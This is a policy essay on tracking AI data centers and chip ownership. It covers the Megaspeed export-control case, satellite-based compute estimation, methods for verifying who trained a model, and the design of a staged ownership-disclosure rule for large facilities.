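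The rule's authorship is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Companies will be asking BIS to explain thresholds and definitions that others chose, though that doesn't make the rule a bad one.

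### Megaspeed

BIS released the rule during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers mostly in Malaysia. It is the best-documented case of officials and journalists being unable to determine who owns a large chip buyer.

Megaspeed was created in 2023 in a split from 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company with ties to state-backed investors, according to The New York Times' October 2025 investigation, *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It soon bought $2 billion of Nvidia chips, mostly through an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to World Trade Scanner's summary of the investigation, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The United States had sanctioned Inspur for aiding China's military. Even if the affiliates rule had been in force, it might not have stopped these purchases, because it governs exports, and a sale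 between two companies in the United States generally isn't an export.

Later reports put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion, according to Johnson. CNN reported that in three years Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) excerpts the CNN report.

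Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia equipment worth thousands of times its cash on hand and had not explained where the money came from, according to Thairath Online. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. This gap is the strongest evidence that chips went somewhere else, but it doesn't show that they went to China. Some could have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit.

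Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. In a statement dated December 23, 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites several times over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has said that the smuggling claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". But Nvidia's statement is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because its then chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an intimate relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Nvidia opened an investigation of him after that acknowledgment, and he has since stepped down.

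The American investigation has gone on for about two years. Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that officials noticed "suspicious activity" in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That October, Senator Cotton's office released a letter asking the Commerce Department to look into Megaspeed's "suspicious ownership".

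According to Stanciuc (2026), the New York Times reported that Commerce halted its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. Eight days later, the Department of Justice (2026) and Commerce issued a joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information. They said the Justice Department had taken the lead in a criminal investigation. They promised to prosecute any crime that "may have occurred", without saying that one had.

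The government cut off Megaspeed's supply before the outcome was known. By November 24, Commerce had added the company to its trade blacklist, so American companies need a license to sell it technology, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. If the affiliates rule is back in force, the listing should also cover any company that Megaspeed owns at least half of. Otherwise, a subsidiary with a different name may still be able to buy American technology.

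### Would earlier disclosure have exposed it?

An accurate register of ultimate parents would have shown Megaspeed's link to 7Road before the 2023 split, but might have shown no Chinese parent afterward. A test based only on the buyer's ownership on the day of sale misses this history, although a seller that knew about the split would have had good reason to ask who took over the shares and who paid for them.

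Knowing the name of Megaspeed's current owner might not have helped much. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, told The New York Times that the company raised "many red flags", including its ownership claims. Nvidia therefore had an ownership claim, and the difficulty was deciding whether to believe it. If the declared owner was acting for somebody else, a mandatory form would have recorded the same name.

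Other information looks more useful in hindsight. A company with very little cash would have found it hard to answer a question about where the money came from. Bloomberg's discrepancy came from comparing import records with the chips on site, and anyone with access to both can do that without knowing who the owner is.

Disclosure of Megaspeed's owners wouldn't have identified its customers either. If every chip had stayed in Malaysia, BIS's 2009 advice suggests that the rentals would have been legal even if every customer had been Chinese, although BIS may now disagree. Under the November rule, such rentals would need a license above the threshold. The chip purchases would also need one, because Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries. Megaspeed could avoid that requirement only by showing that it had an American parent, so BIS wouldn't have to prove that its parent was Chinese.

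Singapore's investigation shows how much depends on what buyers tell their suppliers. Police and customs officers began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged* (2026) announced new charges, apparently in a separate case, of defrauding server suppliers by false representation.

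A customer's signed statement to a supplier about its owners may be false, but it can still help prosecutors later. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the country doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors can't charge a company simply for breaking BIS's rules. They can charge it with lying to a supplier, but only if it made a false statement.

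## From a facility's owner to the developer training a model

Export rules depend largely on what companies tell each other about their owners and customers. Verifying those statements requires enough independent evidence to check them against. Bloomberg did some of this checking when it compared Megaspeed's chip imports with the number of chips Nvidia had seen in Megaspeed's data centers. Showing who trained a frontier model takes much more evidence, and ownership records supply only part of it.

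### Five claims to establish

To show that OpenAI trained a particular model at Abilene, an investigator would have to show that the facility exists, that it holds enough chips, that Oracle controls them, that OpenAI used them at the relevant time, and that it used them to train that model.

Each claim builds on the ones before it, so doubts accumulate. If she is 90% sure of each of the five claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, she is only 59% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁵). If ownership records removed all doubt about who controls the chips, she would be 66% sure.

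| Claim | Evidence that would establish it | Do ownership records help? |
|---|---|---|
| The facility exists | Satellite images, permits, utility records | Yes, if they cover the site |
| It holds this many chips | Power and cooling estimates, purchase records, a count by inspectors | Somewhat, because the chip owner's name suggests which chips are inside |
| This company controls them | Invoices, leases, serial numbers that match shipping records | Yes, if they cover the chips as well as the building |
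| This customer used them at this time | The compute provider's contracts, bills and usage logs | Only by showing which company has the logs |
| The use was training this model | Reruns of parts of the training, signed logs from the chips, sensor readings, staff testimony | Hardly at all |

### Finding a building and estimating its chips

Outsiders can often establish that a facility exists and estimate how many chips it holds without the owner's help. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this.

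They first look for candidate sites in company announcements, news reports, social media posts and databases. Sometimes a vague location is enough. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon data center in Indiana. Because they knew the owner, they knew what kind of building to look for.

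The next step is to check that the building is an AI data center rather than a warehouse or a factory. An AI data center usually has large cooling units on the roof or alongside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

The researchers also use the cooling units to estimate how much power the site's computing equipment can draw, because nearly all of that power becomes heat. They count and measure the units and their fans, then estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. To get the power of the computing equipment, they multiply this capacity by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.

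One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The estimates are usually less accurate than that. Epoch AI says the real capacity could be as little as half or as much as twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted the model partly to fit those same figures, so predictions for new sites may be less accurate.

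Air quality permits provide a separate check. Companies normally need one for diesel generators, which pollute the air, and the application often gives the number of generators and planned buildings and the name of the facility's owner. Permits also cover buildings that nobody has started yet, but plans change. The largest AI sites also increasingly install less backup power than they would need to run at full capacity. For Abilene, Epoch AI found six sources that put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, including cooling, and settled on 147.

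The last step is to estimate the number of chips from the power. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of computing equipment and its chips draw 1,000 watts each. For servers that don't come from Nvidia, Epoch AI adds 74% to the chips' power draw to cover the rest of the server and the networking equipment. Each chip therefore accounts for 1,740 watts, and the site could hold about 57,000 of them.

That calculation requires knowing the type of chip, which isn't visible from above. Epoch AI usually infers it from the owner and the date. It assumes that a Google data center running in early 2026 has Google's own recent chips, and that a Microsoft one running by mid-2025 has Nvidia's B200. If it had the wrong company, it could miscount the chips. So knowing who owns the chips, rather than who owns the facility, can improve estimates of a site's compute.

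### How much outsiders can see

Epoch AI's database of AI data centers has grown quickly. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites, with about 15% of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of delivered compute, according to *AI data centers*. On December 3 the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database now lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.1 gigawatts.

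The other half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on big sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of those it covers are in the United States. But some sites would be hard to find even in a deliberate search. Amazon's standard data centers, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, and some local governments don't publish permits.

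Epoch AI acknowledges that images can also leave it unclear who owns and who uses the chips. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses it or how much of it they use, because deals between AI developers and cloud companies are often secret.

Satellite images are useful for checking companies' claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* looked at a data center that Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest the steel was only nearing completion in August.

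The same report looked at Colossus 1 in Memphis. The local utility had said that one of the site's new substations would supply 150 megawatts. Images showed another of about the same size, so an analyst could guess that it would supply about as much, and the utility's figures later supported this. According to the report, aerial photographs also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, when xAI's permits allowed 15. The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the report isn't a fully independent test of the method.

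The Federation of American Scientists found images much less useful once a data center is running, when the main visible change may be the cars in the parking lot. It also thinks images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI succeeded in Mississippi, but its researchers already knew the county and the company. Searching a whole country for a site nobody has mentioned would be far harder.

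### Who controls the chips

The best evidence of who controls the chips is an inventory of serial numbers that inspectors can compare with purchase and shipping records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that could be in use within about a year and rates on-site inspections as established and highly effective, but also invasive and expensive. Inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers and look through the facility's equipment records.

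*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls physical inspection "currently deployable", and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion, provided that countries let inspectors in. Inspectors also need to know which chips a facility should contain, but American export rules generally don't require companies to keep inventory logs. The exception is a program for approved foreign data centers, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

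Inspectors can also be fooled. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accused three men with links to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to replace machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore have to test whether the machines work, not just read the labels.

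Some cheaper methods need less access. An auditor can direct a live video tour, although a company could stage the tour or fake the video with AI. An exporter can ask a customer to return a particular chip at short notice. A trusted server can send a message to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds proves that the chip is within 750 kilometers of the server.

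A timing check shows roughly where a chip is but not who controls it, because the owner can sell the chip or rent it out without moving it. Ownership records are most useful for filling this gap, if they name the chip's owner as well as the building's. At Abilene, inspectors could check Oracle's entry against its purchase records.

### Who used them, and when

For rented chips, most of the evidence is in the cloud provider's billing records, which outsiders have no routine way to see. Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits", in which an outsider checks how much computing capacity the provider supplied to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly invasive. Nobody uses them yet to enforce export controls.

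If ownership records named the chip owner, an auditor would at least know whom to ask. If the customer had rented through a reseller, as Larkspur did in the earlier example, the auditor would need the reseller's records too. If the developer owns its chips, there are no rental bills to examine, so the auditor would have to rely on internal logs that the developer controls.

Several companies often share a data center, so images and power figures for the whole site set only an upper limit on how much computing power any one of them could have used. The date also matters because a site's user can change while its owner stays the same, as when Colossus 1 went from xAI's use to Anthropic's.

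If somebody breaks a rule in a shared facility, the provider and the customer can blame each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using reporting duties to work out who is responsible. A report from the provider implicates the customer, while a provider that stays silent looks complicit. This works only if the verifier (the government or international body doing the checking) already knows which company had the duty to report.

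### Whether the work was training

Much of the research on proving what chips did builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit for monitoring large training runs. Under his proposal, the developer keeps a record of the training, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen parts of the training on trusted chips to see whether the results roughly match the record.

The verifier needs to rerun only part of the training. Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 segments and has faked 50 of them. If the verifier reruns 60 at random, it has about a 95% chance of including at least one fake. However, a developer might be able to construct a record of training it never did that still passes this test. Baker and colleagues say that catching this would take further tests, some of which researchers have yet to develop.

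A rerun also shows only that the declared training happened. The developer might have trained another model on the same chips and left it out of the record, so the verifier needs to account for all the computing the site did. If the chips could have performed far more operations than the declared work required, or used more power than that work should have needed, the developer needs to explain the difference.

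Chips could produce their own evidence through hardware-based attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about what it ran, using a secret key that its owner can't read or change. Companies including Nvidia and Google already sell or have announced chips with some of the necessary features, and Britain's AI Security Institute used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features from Intel and AMD. Fixing a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

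Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because a verifier can add them to chips that are already installed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data center's clusters and the outside world. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used readings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew while training models, running them and doing unrelated work. In some of the recordings, the chip was training during periods labeled as serving users, which is useful to study because a developer hiding its training would probably mislabel it in the same way. But much more work is needed to get from measurements on an H200 in a test setup to a reliable check on a hall with 100,000 chips.

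Staff may be an easier source of evidence than hardware, because verifiers could interview them and protect whistleblowers without waiting for new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini, so it would be difficult to keep everyone quiet about a secret model of that kind. A smaller, carefully chosen team might keep the secret, and Baker and colleagues expect the number of people needed to fall as AI does more of the work.

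They conclude that a determined government could probably get around both the chip features and the monitoring devices until research makes substantial progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, addresses this by requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work.

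A willing developer can make this much easier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute between activities. The company also plans to let outside evaluators work inside it, with access to data and systems comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. An evaluator with that access could learn what a training run was for without measuring electric currents, but only while the company continues to cooperate.

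### Training across many sites

A developer could also split a training run across several buildings, each too small to attract attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that large runs will stay in a few big data centers unless an international agreement bans them. A ban would give violators a reason to spread the work out.

Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If a company ran 20 sites of 8 megawatts each, all under different LLC names, satellites might miss every one, though together the sites could hold about 160,000 H100s.

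Knowing the ultimate parent would help in this case. Baker and colleagues treat chips in different places as one large cluster if a single entity controls them, and a register of parents could show that the 20 LLCs belong to the same company. If the developer instead rented from 20 unrelated providers, the register wouldn't help, and the verifier would have to combine the providers' customer lists.

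### Frontier models that need less compute

Falling compute needs are a more serious problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The 10^26 figure also covers the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

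These numbers are small compared with what the largest sites can do. If Abilene's chips ran 8-bit operations at 40% of their rated speed, the whole site would perform 10^26 operations in about 34 hours, and 2% of its chips could do it in ten weeks. Even an excellent estimate of Abilene's total power would not let an outside observer notice a training run of that size.

On the same assumptions, a small site with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about five months and 10^25 in about two weeks. A building near the limit of what satellites reliably detect could therefore match the final training compute of some recent frontier models. But developing a model also takes experiments, and a secret project might not have Anthropic's methods or staff.

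Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, that outsiders have also tended to overestimate how much compute the company uses. AI developers usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. An investigator who estimated the size of a training run from the model's abilities could look for a much bigger data center than the one used to train it.

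The LessWrong commenter backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on tracking compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan wrote about most Claude models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest ones used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov's objection is fair, but it may not hold for long if training keeps getting more efficient.

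Some proposals would measure progress in other ways. Most of Kaplan's article is about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It reflects what a model has learned more directly than the number of chips does, but a verifier could not determine it from satellite images or ownership records and would need access to the model or the developer's records.

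### A declared baseline for a treaty

A complete list of owners would be most useful to a treaty as a baseline. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare which large computing clusters they own and, separately, what they use them for. The owner list would supply the first declaration, and the verifier could then look for anything missing from it.

Suppose analysts find 500 buildings in a country that look like large data centers from above. Without a list of declared data centers, they would have to investigate all 500. If the country has declared 488 of them, they can start with the other 12. Some will turn out to be ordinary data centers without AI chips, and inspectors could visit the rest.

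The baseline also makes a violation easier to prove. If the treaty makes failing to declare an AI data center a violation, a verifier who finds an undeclared one needs to show only that the site exists, holds enough chips to require declaration, and isn't on the list. The verifier doesn't have to show which model someone trained there.

A plain list of addresses would do much of this. Adding the chip owners' names would let the verifier compare each company's purchases with the chips at its declared sites. Far more chips have a known owner than a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to a company. Epoch AI's database of sites covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute.

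This comparison would reveal large gaps but not small ones. If broken chips, chips in storage and clerical errors made the declared total wrong by just 1%, the discrepancy would be about 200,000 chips, or 20 times the number at a hidden site with 10,000 chips. The list would have to be accurate to within about 0.05% for the comparison alone to reveal such a site.

For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as compute needs fall. Monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips should remain workable for longer. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so a treaty body could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. If it did that reliably, it would need to do the hard search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. A country that already had an accurate register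 of chip owners would have a head start, though it would still need to update the register when chips changed hands.

A company or government that wanted to hide a site would leave it off the list. The baseline therefore works only alongside independent searches, chip sales records and people willing to talk. A government might also worry that an enemy could use a list of its most important data centers to choose bombing targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

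## Designing an ownership disclosure rule for large AI data centers

A treaty's list of declared sites would have to start with a domestic law that requires companies to file the information. The closest precedents are a US requirement to report large computing clusters, which lasted from 2023 to 2025, and a European database of data centers that is still running. Neither covers all five layers of a facility, and each has problems that a better rule would need to fix.

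### The American cluster reports

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about industries that matter to national defense. In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models.

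BIS proposed a permanent version that September in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to email BIS every quarter if it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company could stop filing only after confirming for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report.

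This duty applied to companies that held or used the chips. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported the cluster and OpenAI its large training runs, but Lancium, Crusoe and Blue Owl's funds would have had nothing to file. The topics that BIS's follow-up questions had to cover all concerned models, including who owned and possessed the weights (the numbers that training produces). BIS could also have asked who owned the building, but the proposal did not require it to.

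BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to file. CCIA, a technology trade group, objected in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) that quarterly filing was too heavy a burden on companies and would leave BIS with large amounts of information to review quickly. The first objection is weak for a company that can afford 100,000 chips. The second is stronger, because the filings are useful only if BIS has time to read them.

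Donald Trump ended the duty when he revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and there is no sign that BIS ever finished the rule. The duty would have been harder to remove if Congress had written it into law.

### The European database

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers any data center whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, whether or not it runs AI. By May 15 each year, the operator must report the names and contact details of the data center's owner and operator, the municipality, the type of facility and its opening date, along with figures on power, floor area, energy and water.

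The regulation doesn't define "owner", and its form has no field for an ultimate parent, so a shell company could apparently enter its own name as the owner. The form also has no field for the names of customers in a colocation data center, who install their own servers in someone else's building, so it doesn't show who owns those chips. Operators can even collect their customers' figures through an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism", so they might not know how much power each customer used.

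The Commission sees every entry, and each national government sees those for its own territory. Both must keep the entries for individual sites confidential, and the public gets only totals for each country and for the EU. But the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA) notes that the directive behind the regulation requires operators to make the owner's and operator's names public. The information available to residents therefore depends on how each country has written the directive into its own law.

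Hale (2026) reported in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* that most data centers were still withholding their water and electricity figures in October 2026. The regulation's articles set no penalty for failing to file, so any fine has to come from another law.

The EU is now adding public labels for data centers. On September 21, 2026, the Commission published the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*, which grades individual sites. A March 2026 draft, the *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791*, would have put each site's name, operator, region and size category on the label, but not its owner. The Commission revised the draft in July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, so the final label may differ.

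Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, objects that the labels show efficiency grades instead of the figures the Commission holds. *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) explains why the newsroom has challenged this secrecy before the committee, which reviews whether governments respect the public's right to environmental information. Efficiency grades are also nearly useless for estimating compute, because a 1-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt site can both get an A.

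The European Parliament and the Council had two months to examine the scheme, and the first labels should appear in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). On its campaign page *Write to MEPs* (2026), WeMove Europe urged members of the Parliament to object to the confidentiality clause by November 9. It is unclear whether they objected.

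### Bills in Congress

Three American bills from 2026 would require data centers to disclose information, but none expressly requires them to name their owners or users. The *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (S.4213) and the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (S.5054) are Senate bills about energy and water. The *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8488) is a House bill about notifying communities before a project starts.

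| Bill | Sites covered | Must the filing name owners? | Must it name users? | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.4213 | 25 megawatts or more | No | No | Regional totals |
| H.R. 8488 | AI-focused sites of any size | Not expressly | No | Location, resources needed and environmental impact |
| S.5054 | 25 megawatts or more | No | No | Each site's water, electricity, backup power and setback details |

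H.R. 8488 comes closest to requiring ownership disclosure. It defines an owner as anyone with legal title to, a lease on, or a controlling stake in the land, infrastructure or "computing assets". At the Abilene site, that would include Lancium, the joint venture and Oracle. All the companies involved would have to issue one joint disclosure, and each would be liable if it was missing or incomplete. A joint press release would normally name the companies behind it, but the bill only requires it to state the location, resources and environmental impact, so the companies could plausibly sign as three LLCs.

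S.5054 would cancel any part of an NDA that blocked a required disclosure, but the owner's name isn't a required disclosure, so an NDA could still hide it. S.4213 lets states ask operators for "such other information as the State may require", so a state could add owners and users to the form. Affected local governments could then see the report on request, but the public couldn't.

The law firm King & Spalding doesn't expect S.5054 to pass in its current form this session, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A House bill, the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department survey data centers' resource use.

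New York's RAISE Act regulates the developers of frontier models instead of data centers. It may also require the largest developers to tell the state who owns them. Even if it does, a filing from OpenAI would list shareholders such as Microsoft but would not show that Oracle owns the chips in Abilene or that Crusoe owns the buildings.

### Which facilities to cover

The 25-megawatt threshold in the Senate bills is a sensible starting point. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server, network and cooling, so 25 megawatts can run about 18,000 of them. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, these chips perform about 7 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 160 days.

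The same assumptions make it possible to compare the thresholds in other rules:

| Rule or bill | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kilowatts | 360 | 22 years |
| US remote-access export rule | 12,000,000 TPP | 760 | 10.5 years |
| S.4213 and S.5054 | 25 megawatts | 18,000 | 160 days |
| Delaware's NDA bill | 100 megawatts | 71,000 | 41 days |
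| BIS's 2024 proposal | 10^20 operations per second | 100,000 | 29 days |

Under the 2024 proposal, a developer with a cluster just below the threshold would still have had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, but BIS would have had no separate list of clusters that size to check against.

A disclosure threshold set in megawatts exempts more computing power as chips become more efficient. If a 25-megawatt site had chips as efficient as Abilene's and used a fifth of its power for cooling, it would have about 25,000 H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 operations in about 120 days. Training in 8-bit would cut that to about 60 days, and also doubling chip efficiency would cut it to about a month.

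A threshold in TPP doesn't have this problem, because the 18,000 H100s come to roughly 280 million TPP whatever their power draw. But nobody can see TPP from outside the building, while utilities can measure megawatts and satellite analysts can estimate them.

A rule could combine a chip threshold with a power threshold. Any site with AI chips totaling 280 million TPP would file a disclosure, and any data center above 25 megawatts that didn't file would have to sign a statement that it was below the chip limit. This would avoid arguments about what counts as an AI data center. The tax part of S.5054 counts a site if at least 20% of it "is used for developing or operating artificial intelligence", but King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20%.

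Companies could split their chips among sites that each fall below 25 megawatts. The simplest fix is to add up the capacity of all sites that have the same ultimate parent or serve the same user, and to require filings for all of them once the total passes the limit. The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold makes splitting almost pointless, since a company would need more than 50 sites to hide 25 megawatts. But it also covers thousands of chips used for ordinary office computing rather than AI.

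A regulator should be able to lower the rule's size threshold, wherever it is first set. Some recent frontier models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and 18,000 H100s can perform 10^25 in about 16 days. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update the order's thresholds. The two Senate bills fix the threshold at 25 megawatts, so changing it would take another act of Congress.

### Which layers, and who files

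No single company can accurately describe the whole facility. Crusoe may not know how Oracle divides its chips among customers, and Oracle may not know who has invested in Blue Owl's funds. The EU makes the operator responsible for all the reporting, which works for a building that one company owns and uses. H.R. 8488 makes all the companies involved jointly responsible, which gives each a reason to check the others but could also make a landlord liable if its tenant lies.

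It would be better for each company to sign for its own layer and name the companies it contracts with in the layers on either side. At Abilene, Lancium would name Crusoe as its ground tenant, the joint venture would name Oracle as the building's tenant, and Oracle would name OpenAI as the user. These filings would record the contracts between layers, which ownership registers leave out. They would also help the regulator spot missing filings, because a landlord would name its tenant even if the tenant had filed nothing. The regulator would find an AI developer with its own chips in a rented hall this way.

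Each filer would name its ultimate parent, and companies without a listed parent would also name their beneficial owners. Because a filer could be a front company, each would also have to state whom it is acting for.

Operators should only have to name users above a minimum size, since Amazon can't file a new form every time a startup rents eight chips. A reasonable cutoff might be a tenth of the site threshold, or about 1,800 H100-equivalents, rented for at least a month. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $2.6 million a month, so few customers would be listed. If a customer is a reseller, the filing should also name any of the reseller's customers above the cutoff.

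### When to file

The precedents set widely different filing dates. H.R. 8488 would require a public announcement 180 days before the first "definitive step", which includes signing a binding purchase or option contract for land zoned or designated for an AI data center. If the announcement named the company, landowners and rivals would learn about it while secrecy still had financial value. But farmland that has not yet been rezoned may not count, so a company could sign options on it before making the announcement.

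S.5054 would require the first report 180 days before a site starts operating. By then, the buildings are up and the zoning vote is long past. The EU's deadline is even later. A data center that opened in January 2026 wouldn't have to file until May 2027. The March draft of the rating scheme would let unopened sites enter "DESIGN" instead of an opening date, which suggests that the Commission expects some earlier filings.

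One date can't work for every layer, because companies settle the layers at different times. A property developer may have land but no tenant, and a tenant may have a lease but no chips. The filing therefore has to grow with the project:

- The buyer of the land and its ultimate parent file with the regulator when they sign the first purchase option or ask a utility for a large connection.
- The tenant files when it signs the lease.
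- The chip owner files when the chips arrive.
- The chip owner reports a new large user, or the departure of an old one, within 30 days.

The last of these is the most important for compute governance. An annual filing could be wrong for most of a year after a change like Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1.

### Public, confidential or staged

A fully public register would help neighbors the most and be the easiest to correct, because Epoch AI could compare the entries with its satellite estimates and local reporters could notice if the named tenant's trucks never showed up. But making every entry public from the start would remove the early secrecy that helps companies buy land without owners holding out for higher prices.

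A confidential register would solve that problem and still help with KYC checks and verification. The 2024 proposal took this approach. Under the Defense Production Act, BIS could publish a company's answers only if the president decided that keeping them secret would harm national defense. But nobody outside the government can find mistakes in a confidential register. Residents also get no information from it, as Lighthouse Reports found in Europe.

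A staged register seems best. The regulator would get the owners' names early. The public would get them once the company had bought the land or secured options on all of it, or 90 days before the first local vote, whichever came first. The vote deadline has to apply even if the company hasn't secured all the land, because otherwise it could stay anonymous by leaving one parcel unbought. As under Pima County's rule, the company could still sign its options in secret before the public disclosure.

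Under a staged rule, Beaver Dam residents would have learned of Meta's involvement by April 2024, 90 days before the first council vote and a year before Bloomberg reported it.

The drawback is that a federal agency would hold commercially valuable secrets for a few months or years, and an official could leak a company's name or buy its shares. The agency would need rules against trading and would probably need to limit access to a few people. Companies already trust dozens of local officials with the same information under NDAs, so a small federal office isn't obviously riskier.

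### Sabotage, espionage and trade secrets

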